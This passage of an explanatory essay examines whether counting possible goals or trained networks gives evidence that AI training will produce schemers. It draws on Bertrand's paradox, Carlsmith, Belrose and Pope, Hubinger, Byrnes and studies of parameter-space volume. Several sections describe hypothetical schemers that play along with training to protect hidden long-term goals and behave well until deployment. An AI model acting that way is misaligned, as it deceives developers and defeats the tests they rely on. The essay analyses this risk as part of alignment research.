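There are far more ways to arrange matter without people than with them, but this matters only if an AI is as likely to care about one arrangement of atoms as about any other. With infinitely many worlds, even ordinary volume has no workable counterpart, and one has to specify how the scores of different worlds are related. Gallow assumes they are independent, which is only one possible choice.

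### Can the principle be repaired?

Philosophers have not simply given up on the principle. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, holds that there are only two strategies for resolving Bertrand's paradox. One is to say that the question conflates several problems, and the other is to show that it is a single problem with a single answer.

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, takes the second approach and argues that the answer is 1/2. He imagines someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. The question doesn't specify the size of the circle or its exact position, so if there is a definite answer, it can't change when we make the circle slightly smaller or move it slightly to one side. For the answer to be the same at every size, the probability that a chord's midpoint lies within a distance $r$ of the centre has to be

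$$\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^q$$

for some positive number $q$. That eliminates the method of picking two ends. Picking a distance corresponds to $q=1$ and picking a midpoint to $q=2$, and only $q=1$ survives when we also require that moving the circle make no difference.

Jaynes also tested his prediction by experiment. He and a colleague tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across, and the lengths of 128 chords fitted the prediction closely. He attributed this result to the tosser's limited skill rather than to ignorance. Any other pattern of chords would vary from one circle to another nearby, and a person tossing straws from that height doesn't have the skill to produce such variation.

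The result depends on the straws. If we instead throw darts at the circle and treat each hole as the midpoint of a chord, the natural answer is 1/4. If we choose the two ends by spinning a pointer at the centre twice, it is 1/3. Each procedure has its own symmetries, so we need to know something about how the chord is chosen before we can say which symmetries the answer should respect.

Even then, the symmetries may be impossible to satisfy. Jaynes admits he can't solve the problem of how likely a mixture is to be at least three quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. He suspects that the problem leaves too much unspecified for any distribution to respect every symmetry. The cube factory has a similar difficulty. To treat length, area and volume alike, we would have to make a side between a quarter and half a foot as likely as one between half a foot and a foot, and so on toward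 zero. There are infinitely many such intervals, and they can't all have the same positive probability.

An endless list of goals is in the same position. If the names of the goals make no difference, each goal must have the same probability, and no distribution achieves that. Jaynes would probably not treat the names as irrelevant. He says the statement of a problem must include any circumstance that common sense tells us may influence the result, or we have no right to expect the prediction to come true. The training data and the rewards are clearly such circumstances. Swapping "human flourishing" and "paperclips" turns a problem about an AI trained on human writing into a quite different problem. Developers are also aiming for particular goals, unlike a person who tosses straws with no control over where they land.

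Huemer proposes a different repair, which is to assign equal probabilities only at the most basic level of explanation. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag of red, blue and green marbles, and switches a lamp on if it is red and off otherwise. The marble's colour explains the state of the lamp, so we should give each colour a probability of 1/3. The probability that the lamp is on is then 1/3, not the 1/2 we would get by treating on and off as equally likely. Similarly, if a car takes between one and two hours to travel 100 miles, its speed explains the journey time, so we should spread our probability evenly over speeds from 50 to 100 miles per hour. This gives a 2/3 chance that the journey takes less than an hour and a half, whereas spreading our probability evenly over times would give 1/2.

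Another of Huemer's examples is closer to AI. Scientists have made an artificial brain and put it in one of four million possible physical states. In 100,000 of these it is in pain, in 50,000 it feels pleasure, and in the rest it feels neither. Huemer treats the physical states as equally likely because they determine what the brain feels, so the probability of pain is 100,000 out of four million, or 2.5%. He rejects the answer of 1/3, which comes from treating pain, pleasure and neither as equally likely.

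If an AI's parameters determine its goal as the physical state determines the feeling, Huemer's rule forbids starting with equal probabilities for goals. At most, we could start with equal probabilities for parameter settings. But those settings result in turn from the starting values, the data and the training algorithm. Developers choose the data, the algorithm and the distribution from which the computer draws the starting values, so we are not very ignorant at the most basic level. The rule would allow us to count goals only if a goal came first and explained the rest of the system, which is roughly what Belrose and Pope call goal realism.

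Huemer calls his proposal only a partial solution. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, finds it unclear how the rule would apply to the cube factory. Presumably it depends on the machinery. If a machine cuts blocks to a length set by a dial, the length explains the volume, but if it fills expanding moulds with measured amounts of plastic, the volume explains the length. Huemer also accepts that we often don't know which level is most basic, so he proposes using the most basic one we are aware of and revising our probabilities when we discover a deeper one. This might have excused someone for counting goals before anybody knew how powerful AIs would be made, but it doesn't excuse someone who knows about gradient descent.

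Huemer developed the rule mainly to explain how we can learn from experience. His example is an unspecified physical process with two outcomes, but an AI that passes or fails tests will do just as well. Suppose it has passed 98 tests in a row. If every sequence of passes and failures is equally likely, then 98 passes followed by another pass is exactly as likely as 98 passes followed by a failure. The chance that it will pass the next test is still 1/2, so the tests have taught us nothing. Huemer instead spreads the probability evenly over the AI's underlying chance of passing, because that chance explains the results. After $i$ passes in a row, the probability of another is

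$$\frac{i+1}{i+2},$$

which is 99% when $i$ is 98.

Smithson objects that this assumes the underlying chance never changes. A rival hypothesis is that the chance is stable through the 98th test and zero afterwards. Both hypotheses make 98 passes equally likely, so the passes can't alter the odds between them. If we start by giving them equal probabilities and ignore all other hypotheses, the chance of another pass is only half of 99%. The rival hypothesis sounds contrived for most physical processes, but less so for an AI, because a scheming AI might behave well until it is deployed. We can't use indifference to decide whether that hypothesis deserves anything like equal weight, because the answer depends on how AIs come to scheme.

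The philosopher Roger White defends the principle more directly, by arguing that it does not cause the paradoxes. In the case of the cubes, suppose we have no more reason to think that the side is under half a foot than over it, or the reverse. Suppose the same is true of the volume being in the lowest eighth of its range and its being in any other eighth. A side under half a foot means a volume in the lowest eighth, and a side over half a foot means a volume in the top seven eighths. It follows that we have no more reason to believe that the volume is in the top seven eighths than that it is in the second lowest eighth. That is absurd, because the second lowest eighth is only one part of the top seven.

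This argument doesn't use probabilities, so the principle of indifference can't have produced the absurdity. At least one of the claims about our evidence must be false, even though both looked obvious. White's defence is good, and it makes the principle much safer but less useful to anyone who wants to count goals, since we can apply it only after establishing that our evidence is balanced. Our evidence about AI plainly isn't balanced, because we know that developers train these systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful. That training may not make them friendly, but it is a reason to expect some goals more than others.

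### Maps, bets and ignorance

An essay posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026 uses Bertrand's paradox to criticise counting arguments about AI. Its author compares choosing a space of goals to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, although Africa is about fourteen times larger. Describing a complicated future AI only by its goal similarly flattens it onto a simpler space, where some regions may look much bigger than they should. The author does not reject every counting argument, and is as sceptical of confident optimism as of confident pessimism.

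We can check a map of Greenland against a globe. For AI goals, the nearest equivalent to a globe would be the probabilities with which actual training methods produce them. One commenter similarly said that there is a fact about which possibilities are really in play, and that we are merely uncertain what it is. The commenter also thought that friendly goals would have a tiny share on almost any map, which is a separate claim from saying that all goals are equally likely.

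The discussion then turned to what we should believe if we have no idea how the AI's goal will come about. The commenter asked whether the author would give even odds to a superintelligence that spends its time building anime cat-girls. The author replied that deep ignorance of the process doesn't justify even odds, and perhaps doesn't justify any precise number. Some philosophers agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics say the principle of indifference extracts information from ignorance, while its defenders say unequal probabilities would imply knowledge we don't have. The critics answer that a completely ignorant person should use an imprecise probability, such as the whole range from 0 to 1, or none at all.

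The commenter objected that anyone who accepts a bet on superintelligence has an implied probability for the outcome. In the commenter's example, we live in a separate reality, where we will learn what happened with superintelligence but it can't affect us. It would seem ridiculous to refuse an offer of a billion dollars if it spares humanity, in return for our paying one cent if it kills everyone.

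Accepting does reveal something, but not very much. If $p$ is the probability that humanity survives, the bet is favourable when

$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 > (1-p) \times 0.01,$$

or when $p$ is greater than about one in a hundred billion. A person who takes the bet could be nearly certain of extinction, nearly certain of survival or anywhere in between. To pin down a single number, we would need someone who is willing to take one side or the other of every bet, whatever the odds. The author of the essay isn't. The author admits to having some implied probabilities, but is reluctant to bet near even odds and becomes more willing as the odds move away from them.

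This attitude is coherent, and a range of probabilities expresses it quite well. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if humanity survives. Someone whose range is 20% to 80% would buy it for less than 20 cents, sell it for more than 80 cents, and do neither at prices in between. The commenter's bet shows that most people would not act as if they were completely ignorant, with a range from 0% to 100%, but it doesn't show that they have a precise probability.

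However, using ranges can lead a bettor to pass up a sure profit. Suppose someone offers our cautious bettor a ticket on survival for 40 cents and, later, a ticket on extinction for another 40 cents. Neither ticket is attractive enough to buy on its own, yet the two together cost 80 cents and are certain to pay a dollar. A bettor who knows both offers are coming can buy the pair, but then has to judge each purchase as part of a plan and not by the range alone.

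White has another objection to ranges. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, and a friend who does know covers both faces of a fair coin. She writes "true" on one side and "false" on the other, putting the correct word on the heads side. She tosses the coin and it lands showing "true". You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so you should be equally confident of both. Before the toss, you gave heads a probability of exactly 1/2 and the claim a range from 0 to 1. On the usual rule for updating ranges, seeing either word spreads your probability for heads across that whole range. White finds it absurd that tossing a coin you know to be fair should leave you with no idea how it landed, whichever word you see. A defender of ranges can answer that the word ties the coin to something you know nothing about, but the result is still odd.

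Another participant complained that the essay had become an argument against using probabilities for anything new. The author denied this, saying only that the usual methods don't specify where the first probabilities should come from. Huemer raises a related worry about refusing to assign any initial probabilities. Evidence can only adjust existing probabilities, so if those are completely indeterminate, no amount of evidence will make them determinate.

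Anyone who hopes to learn from experiments on AI systems has to exclude some starting probabilities as unreasonable, even without settling on a single one. Suppose we observe something that is ten times as likely if an AI is friendly as if it isn't. If our probabilities for friendliness ranged from 20% to 80% beforehand, they now range from about 71% to 98%. But if we started with every value between 0 and 1, we still have every value between 0 and 1, because some starting values are always low enough to outweigh the evidence.

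## Counting trained networks and the comparison with overfitting

Someone who argues that AIs will probably have bad goals only needs to count the AIs that would do well in training, not every possible goal. Carlsmith (2023) examines this argument at length in *Scheming AIs*. He considers AIs that make plans and carry them out, and assumes that developers use methods broadly like those of 2023 and have no good tools for inspecting a model's thinking. Under these conditions, he puts the chance that training produces a schemer at roughly 25%, a number he says comes from his gut.

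### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period whose results training rewards. Several kinds of model could earn top marks. One has the intended goal of collecting gold coins. Another's goal is the reward itself, and a third's is something that nearly always comes with gold coins. A schemer has a goal that extends beyond the episode, such as maximizing the number of paperclips or staples over all time. It collects coins because it expects good marks to protect its goal from further training and to give it, or other AIs, more power later.

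Carlsmith describes, but doesn't endorse, what he calls the strict counting argument. In this argument, a schemer can earn high reward in training with almost any long-term goal, while every other kind of model needs a fairly specific one. There therefore seem to be more schemers that earn high reward than models of the other kinds that do, so other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

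The claim that almost any long-term goal would give a model reason to scheme assumes that playing along with training protects the goal. But training keeps adjusting the model even while it plays along, and Carlsmith thinks these adjustments may well change its goal. If they do, a model would, whatever its goal, have less reason to scheme.

Carlsmith mainly doubts the inference that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than other models. The inference would be valid if training were equally likely to produce each individual model, but schemers differ from other models in ways that could affect how likely training is to produce them. Suppose, using Carlsmith's made-up ratio, that there are $2^{100}$ schemers' goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent can halve the range of remaining goals. Then 100 extra steps are enough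 to overcome the imbalance, and Carlsmith thinks a very large training run might have more than a million steps. The extra steps help only if something in training favours non-schemers. Reward alone won't if both kinds of model earn the same, but training might favour non-schemers because scheming requires extra computation.

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think that training will avoid it. The number of goals still matters, though it no longer determines a probability. Carlsmith would not give the same weight to the possibility that a model plays along to get its developers a raise, because only one peculiar goal leads to that. He admits that the argument is unprincipled, and wonders whether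 it persuades him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously. Even so, he concludes that much of the reason to expect schemers rests on some form of counting, and that many of the more specific arguments depend on it too.

### The comparison with creationism

Carlsmith also repeats a joke about people who forget selection. They reason that since most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, a car must be very difficult to build. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds the same mistake in creationism. Creationists count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, point out that hardly any work, and compare the chance of finding a working one to the chance that a tornado will assemble a Boeing 747. Some put the odds at one in $10^{77}$ or even one in $10^{150}$.

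These are the odds of getting everything right at once. Natural selection keeps the mutations that help and builds on them, and proteins that work tend to resemble other proteins that work. The proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% similar, so getting from one to the other is fairly easy, although either would be extremely hard to assemble from scratch.

Gyges thinks that predictions of near-certain doom make the same mistake. Developers start with human data and existing systems and change them step by step, so the size of the space of all minds is irrelevant to which ones they will build. *counting arguments in ai safety* has a similar example from biology. Of all the sets of DNA that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to find a selection process that reliably produces legs. Nobody knows how hard it is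 to find a process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill us.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats an AI's goal as a random draw. It is less effective against Carlsmith, who already allows for selection by counting only the models that earn high reward. Natural selection explains why an animal's proteins work, but if several proteins would work equally well, it doesn't explain why the animal has one rather than another. The starting point might explain that, and Gyges is right that developers start from something very human. Gyges also accepts that careless developers could still cause a disaster.

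### The parody

Belrose and Pope dispute the argument from counting successful models by applying the same reasoning to ordinary machine learning. A network that generalises, or does well on new examples, has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything outside its training set. By this reasoning, there are more possible networks that overfit, so training should produce one of them. Before the rise of deep learning, many people did expect models with more parameters than data points to overfit.

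Their numerical example is four-digit addition, a task from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). Each of the two numbers to be added can take 10,000 values, which gives 100 million possible pairs, and there are 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function can assign any of these sums to any pair, so the number of functions is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

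The training set contained 992 problems. If we require the right answers to those and allow any answers to the rest, the number of remaining functions is

$$19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

Only one of them adds correctly everywhere. If they were all equally likely, a network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any new problem right. With $N$ new problems, its chance of getting at least half of them right would be roughly

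$$\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{19{,}999}}\right)^{N} \approx 10^{-185{,}000{,}000}.$$

Belrose and Pope point out that real networks do generalise on this task, though they don't say how accurately. Weighting all functions equally also conflicts with the results in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, where performance varied with the number of training problems along a regular curve, with each point averaged over more than 1,000 networks. Under equal weighting, the answers to different problems are unrelated, so extra training problems wouldn't help with unseen ones.

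Wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, at least when developers adjust the training settings to the width. Treating all functions as equally likely suggests the opposite, since larger networks can represent more functions and nearly all of the additional ones are useless. The addition experiment is several years old and its task is tiny by current standards, but every useful model since then is further evidence against this weighting.

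### Bad networks close to good ones

Networks can generalise even when they are able to represent bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) showed this with a network trained to sort examples into two classes. Starting from points along the path that training took, the paper searched for bad networks nearby, using a "poisoned" loss that rewarded right answers on the training set and wrong answers on some other examples. It found bad networks close to every point it tried. All of them had nearly perfect accuracy on the training set but less than 53% on the test set, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training ended with perfect accuracy on the training set and 98.5% on the test set.

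At the time it seemed almost miraculous that training had avoided so many bad networks. Later experiments suggest that these networks take up very little of parameter space, even if there is one near every point, just as a dartboard can have a pinhole near every point and still be almost entirely free of holes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) repeated the poisoning experiment on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of objects and animals. The regions of parameter space around the poisoned networks were typically much smaller than those around normal ones. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to make the regions noticeably smaller.

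*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) found the same with a newer type of image classifier that has 3.4 million parameters. Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network, measure how far they can move in random directions before its behaviour changes by a set amount, and calculate a volume from those distances. The poisoned network's volume was larger than the normal one's for much of training, while the poison was only slowing its training. It fell below the normal network's volume after about 30,000 steps, around when the poisoned network began to overfit.

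These estimates are delicate, because volume in $n$ dimensions grows with the $n$-th power of distance. With 3.4 million dimensions, increasing every distance by 1% multiplies the volume by

$$1.01^{3{,}400{,}000} \approx 10^{14{,}700}.$$

A few unusually long directions can therefore account for nearly all of the volume, and random sampling will probably miss them. Scherlis and Belrose correct for this by sampling flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

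### Functions, programs and parameters

The volumes are relevant to an objection from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who says Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Hubinger thinks they should have counted programs or parameter settings, many of which can compute the same function.

He illustrates this with a finite set of data points that lie on a straight line. The counting argument is that the line can be continued in only one way, while a program that memorises the points can do anything elsewhere, so memorising programs outnumber the others and a learner should end up with one of them. Hubinger says this wrongly assumes that there is only one way to implement the line. Adding comments or other useless bits to the shortest program that draws the line gives new programs that draw the same line.

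Suppose every program is exactly 1,000 bits long. Drawing the line takes 100 particular bits, and the other 900 can be anything, so $2^{900}$ programs draw it. Storing the data points in a table takes 400 particular bits. The other 600 determine what the program does elsewhere, or do nothing, so there are $2^{600}$ memorising programs. The line-drawing programs outnumber the memorising ones by $2^{300}$ to one, even though the line-drawing programs all compute the same function.

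The same method can be applied to schemers. Suppose it takes $h$ bits to specify the intended goal, and $d$ bits to specify whatever a schemer needs that an honest model doesn't. If a schemer's goal can be anything at all, the bits that specify it are free, and

$$\frac{\text{number of schemers}}{\text{number of honest models}} = 2^{\,h-d}.$$

If $h$ is 50 and $d$ is 20, schemers are about a billion times as common as honest models, and swapping the two numbers reverses the ratio. The researcher Steven Byrnes describes the case for a large ratio of schemers to honest models by noting that "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". A program with the shorter string could take whatever random bits came next in memory as its goal. Carlsmith suspects that the extra thinking a schemer has to do matters more than what it saves by having a simpler goal, which would make the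 ratio small.

Belrose and Pope objected that giving shorter programs more weight is a substantive assumption about what is likely, rather than a form of indifference. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from indifference about bits, with each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. Gyges uses the same weighting to argue against predictions of doom, because it concentrates probability on simple possibilities. But the weighting doesn't favour either side by itself, since a simple goal can also be lethal.

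*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* provides some of the best evidence on whether neural networks resemble these programs. The researchers used networks in which every parameter is either 1 or −1, so that each setting of the parameters counts equally. Even the simplest network had about 76,000 parameters, which gives far too many settings to check, so they took a random walk through the settings, steering away from combinations of training and test accuracy that the walk had already visited often. The amount of steering needed to visit every combination equally often shows how common each one is. The table gives results for the simplest network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of pictures of clothes. "Typical fit" is the most common test accuracy among settings that get every training image right. Guessing would give 10%.

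| Training images | Digits: typical fit | Digits: gradient descent | Clothes: typical fit | Clothes: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

If all functions were equally likely, the typical fit would score about 10% however many images it was trained on. When all parameter settings are equally likely, the typical fit generalises, and it improves with more data. Hubinger is therefore right that the parody depends on counting functions. But gradient descent did better still, so it has a bias of its own that counting settings does not measure. In most cases this advantage shrank as the training set grew, but with a deeper network on the digits it widened from 8.3 percentage points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. The networks were tiny, and their parameters, unlike those of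 most real networks, did not vary continuously.

Turner replied to Hubinger that a draft of the parody had included the same diagnosis, and that Hubinger seemed to be counting functions in his own arguments. In a talk, Hubinger had compared three kinds of possible model to Jesus Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. A model with exactly the right values built in is like Christ, and there is essentially only one such model. A model that looks up its values somewhere is like Luther with his Bible, and there are more of these. A model that behaves well because it fears punishment is like Pascal, and there are a huge number of these because such a model can care about anything.

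"Only one Christ" is wrong as a claim about parameter settings. For example, in a network with a layer of 64 units, we can reorder the units along with their connections in $64!$, or about $10^{89}$, ways without changing what the network computes. Hubinger said he had been explaining the argument at a very high level. The reorderings don't refute his conclusion, since they multiply the numbers of Christs and Pascals alike.

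Turner's more serious objection is that nobody knows enough about the volumes of different kinds of network to base an argument on them. Hubinger said he uses the most realistic stand-in he can reason about, such as a measure that favours small circuits or fast programs. His conclusion therefore depends on how closely the stand-in resembles a real network.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw from the starting distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model, would have about a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of producing a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained one. That figure covers only the neighbourhood of one network. To compare schemers with honest models, researchers would first have to know which networks are schemers, then add up the sizes of all the regions that contain each kind. Scherlis and Belrose hope their method will eventually help to detect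 scheming, but it does not yet answer Turner's objection.

### Bob's restaurant

Carlsmith replied to the parody with an example. All we know is that Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday, in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith would give a high probability to Bob having gone to a Chinese restaurant. If every restaurant were equally likely, that probability would be 1,000/1,101, or about 91%.

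We then learn that Bob also went out for entertainment last week. The town has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and Bob played golf. Counting the options would have led us to expect a cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think learning that Bob played golf should change our minds much about the restaurant. Similarly, he thinks it may have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone knew how networks behaved. Learning that networks generalise doesn't force us to dismiss scheming.

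In his 2023 report, Carlsmith had used Bob to make nearly the opposite point. If Bob has a favourite cuisine and we don't know which, the number of restaurants matters much less. Treating the three cuisines as equally likely gives Chinese a probability of only 1/3. Someone who couldn't decide whether to count restaurants or cuisines might average the two answers and get 62%. The hazy argument uses counts in a similar way, to raise a probability without determining it.

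The restaurant example makes counting look more reliable than it is. Restaurants stay open because people eat in them, so a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants is probably one where people like Chinese food. The number of possible goals doesn't reflect any such demand. Carlsmith gives another example that avoids this flaw, in which one of a town's 1,000 inhabitants is a murderer and we have to estimate the probability that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass. About one in a thousand seems right, even though nobody picked the murderer by lottery. Carlsmith thinks that critics of the principle of indifference need to explain why this estimate is reasonable when counting schemers is not. Part of the answer may be that a town divides naturally into people, while a space of goals has no natural units.

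Belrose and Pope think their parody also works against the hazy argument, because there seem to be lots of ways to overfit too. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of the hazy argument for overfitting is a fair reason to trust such arguments less, but it doesn't justify going from giving scheming substantial weight to giving it a 0.1% chance. That would require evidence that training disfavours schemers in particular, and Carlsmith says he would happily focus less on counting if he had such evidence.

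Getting such evidence from the success of deep learning would require finding a property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity might be that property, but Carlsmith worries that schemers could be simple. Belrose and Pope reply that if simplicity favours schemers, it should also favour overfitting, since an overfitting network could give the same answer to everything outside its training set. Carlsmith finds this unconvincing, because a function that fits the training data and then abruptly switches to something else doesn't seem very simple. Consistency between training and test examples doesn't single out honest models either, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both.

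### Schemers that pass every test

Testing a network on new examples reveals overfitting, because an overfitted network gets them wrong. In a reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Byrnes points out that a sufficiently capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, because that is the best way to achieve that goal. It would also get ordinary test questions right. The long record of networks that generalise well is therefore strong evidence against overfitting, but little evidence of why a very capable model would give the right answers.

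This reply depends on the model's abilities. Byrnes accepts that a randomly chosen network almost certainly can't deceive anyone, and that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, couldn't either. But an argument about powerful AI assumes that the model can plan and can understand its training process. Honest models then need the bits for these abilities as much as schemers do, so $d$ in the formula above counts only the additional bits that scheming requires. It can still be above zero, because a deceptive model has to keep track of its false story as well as the truth, which takes extra computation. Byrnes counts this as evidence against scheming, though possibly very weak evidence. He also agrees that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if we have other reasons to rule out scheming.

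The writer Zack Davis had given the parody's main point a grudging +9 in a review, and lowered the score to +1 after reading Byrnes. But Davis still objected to calling any of this a counting argument. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and gets 600 heads. The fact that almost all guesses at the coin's bias are wrong doesn't mean that our estimate from the flips is badly wrong. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the range from 0.57 to 0.63 had 6% of the probability before the flips and has about 95% after them.

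Another participant answered that one can count possibilities and multiply by their probabilities, and that most goals are misaligned on any reasonable measure. Davis replied with the CoinRun experiment, where moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels stopped the AI from running to the end regardless of where the coin was. Astronomically many strange policies would have fitted those levels equally well, but the AI learned to go for the coin. Davis also mentioned chatbots that follow instructions in other languages after developers have trained them on instructions in English. If the number of bad alternatives were enough to make training fail, neither the CoinRun fix nor the chatbot training should have worked.

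Davis and the parody together show that we can't predict what training will produce from the number of ways to perform well in it, although this inference is common. A strict counting argument that relies on it therefore fails. The If Anyone Builds It website's short answer to why an AI would steer towards anything other than what it was trained to steer towards is that there are many ways to perform well in training. But there were also more than $10^{430{,}000{,}000}$ ways to get 992 addition problems right, and networks still learned to add.

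Byrnes's reply still holds, however. Coins with different biases tend to produce different sequences of flips, so we can infer the likely bias from the flips, but capable schemers with different goals would all behave the same way in training. Moving the coin in CoinRun distinguished an AI that wanted the coin from one that wanted to reach the end of the level, because the two then did different things. A schemer that knew what its developers were looking for would fetch the coin wherever they put it. We would then have to rely on the bias of the training method, and the success of ordinary deep learning doesn't show that this bias disfavours schemers.

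The parody also doesn't affect some arguments that depend on the order in which a model learns things. Carlsmith describes a model that happens to acquire a long-term goal, later realizes it is in training, and then does what training rewards in order to protect the goal. How likely this is depends on what the model learns first, which we can't find out by counting finished networks.

Belrose and Pope say that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way humans want, or it wouldn't be economically useful. One commenter thought this credited the networks with work done by their developers. When a system generalises badly, its developers notice, guess what was missing from the data, add it and train again. Released systems therefore generalise well partly because people have corrected them. Developers couldn't correct a schemer this way if it behaved well until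 deployment.

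## Weighting training outcomes instead of goals

Developers who notice and correct an AI's mistakes help to determine which AI they end up releasing. So do the data, the training algorithm and the architecture, which is the layout of the network's layers and connections. Most critics of counting arguments think that we need the probability of a goal $g$ given all of these,

$$P(g \mid \text{architecture, data, algorithm, selection}),$$

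and that the number of possible goals tells us little about it.

The data may matter most. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk on a mathematical theory of how networks learn, notes that training the same architecture on totally different datasets can produce completely different models. Current alignment techniques rely on this, because they are mostly ordinary training methods with different data.

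Nobody can calculate this probability for a large AI system, so people on both sides reason with a measure that is easier to define or estimate. There are four main candidates.

### Four measures

The crudest option is to give every goal equal weight. Gyges likens this to a misuse of the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that any two algorithms that search for good solutions do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. It is a mistake to conclude that clever methods can't beat stupid ones in practice, because the problems people care about resemble one another and are nothing like a random sample of all possible problems. Learning would be impossible if every possible problem were equally likely, so equal weighting is a poor guide to what a learning process will produce.

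Few people openly defend weighting all goals equally. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one participant who takes scheming seriously agreed that we can't adopt a uniform distribution over goals, but doubted that any serious argument had ever assumed one, since the terms "complexity" and "bits" appear in nearly all the earlier arguments. Belrose and Pope replied that when there are many steps between the developers' choices and the AI's goal, we have even less reason to expect a uniform distribution at the end.

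"Complexity" and "bits" suggest weighting by description length, which gives a goal of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. These weights depend on the language. Any two languages that can describe everything a computer can do are intertranslatable, so a goal's lengths in languages $A$ and $B$ satisfy

$$|\ell_A(g) - \ell_B(g)| \le c,$$

where $c$ is the length of a translation program. Mathematicians can often ignore $c$ because they study very long strings. But if $c$ is 100 bits, switching languages could change the weight of a goal by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

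Belrose and Pope also conclude that if the language is efficient, meaning that it gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then a simple goal is likely by definition. We then can't use our intuitive sense of what is simple to find out what is likely. If the language isn't efficient, we need some other reason to think that hypotheses with short descriptions are likely.

One way to avoid choosing a language is to measure what share of a network's possible parameter settings would produce each goal. But the region of settings that produce a given behaviour can have infinite volume. Scherlis and Belrose found, for example, that several pixels play no role in one set of digit images, so the parameters attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the network's behaviour on the set. They solve the problem by weighting each setting by how likely it is to be drawn as the network's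 starting values.

A share of parameter space can also be read as a description length. A region with a share of $p$ corresponds to $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the figure for Pythia 31M, one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, amounts to about 1.2 billion bits. In effect, the architecture and the distribution of starting values act as the description language, which gives simple functions shorter descriptions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* cites evidence that a function's share falls roughly exponentially as its complexity increases. The same line of research found that some settings make networks more chaotic, which weakens the bias towards simplicity and makes the networks generalise worse.

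We want to know how often each goal would result if developers ran the training many times. Each goal's share of parameter space would be a good substitute for this frequency if training found regions in proportion to their size. That assumption is one version of the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalise mainly because good solutions take up more of parameter space than bad ones.

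Some early evidence was encouraging. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) trained networks to reproduce a function whose inputs and outputs are all zeros and ones. It compared how often two variants of SGD found particular functions with how often random sampling would find them among the parameter settings that made no mistakes on the training data. The probabilities were close. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) made the same comparison for a range of architectures and datasets, and concluded that a function's share of parameter space largely determines how likely training is to find it. Smaller differences remained, which depended on choices such as the learning rate and batch size.

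Later results were mixed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* describes how Peleg and Hein drew parameters at random until a network got every training example right. These networks generalised worse than ones trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular simulation and found that typical networks with a low training loss often did as well as trained ones or better. They used far more data than Peleg and Hein, who never went above 32 examples because guessing takes too long with more. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* also reports tests of tiny networks on amounts of data in between. The advantage of gradient descent shrank as the data increased, which suggests that the amount of data explains the conflict.

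Whether the volume hypothesis holds also depends on the network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, for simple cases, that it fails when networks are wide compared with their depth and holds when they are deep compared with their width. In the strongest version of the hypothesis, training picks each setting of the network's parameters exactly in proportion to its starting weight and how well it fits the data. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that training picks whole regions of settings in that proportion.

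All of these studies are about functions on small tasks, and none of them measured the share or frequency of a goal. Measuring frequencies directly would require many training runs, and the largest runs are far too expensive to repeat for this purpose. Even a hundred good outcomes in a hundred runs would leave room for doubt. If 3% of runs went badly, there would still be a chance of

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048,$$

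or nearly 5%, of seeing no bad ones. We would also have to decide what to keep fixed. Repeating a run with the same data and new starting values shows how much depends on luck, while the next powerful AI may come from another company that uses different data.

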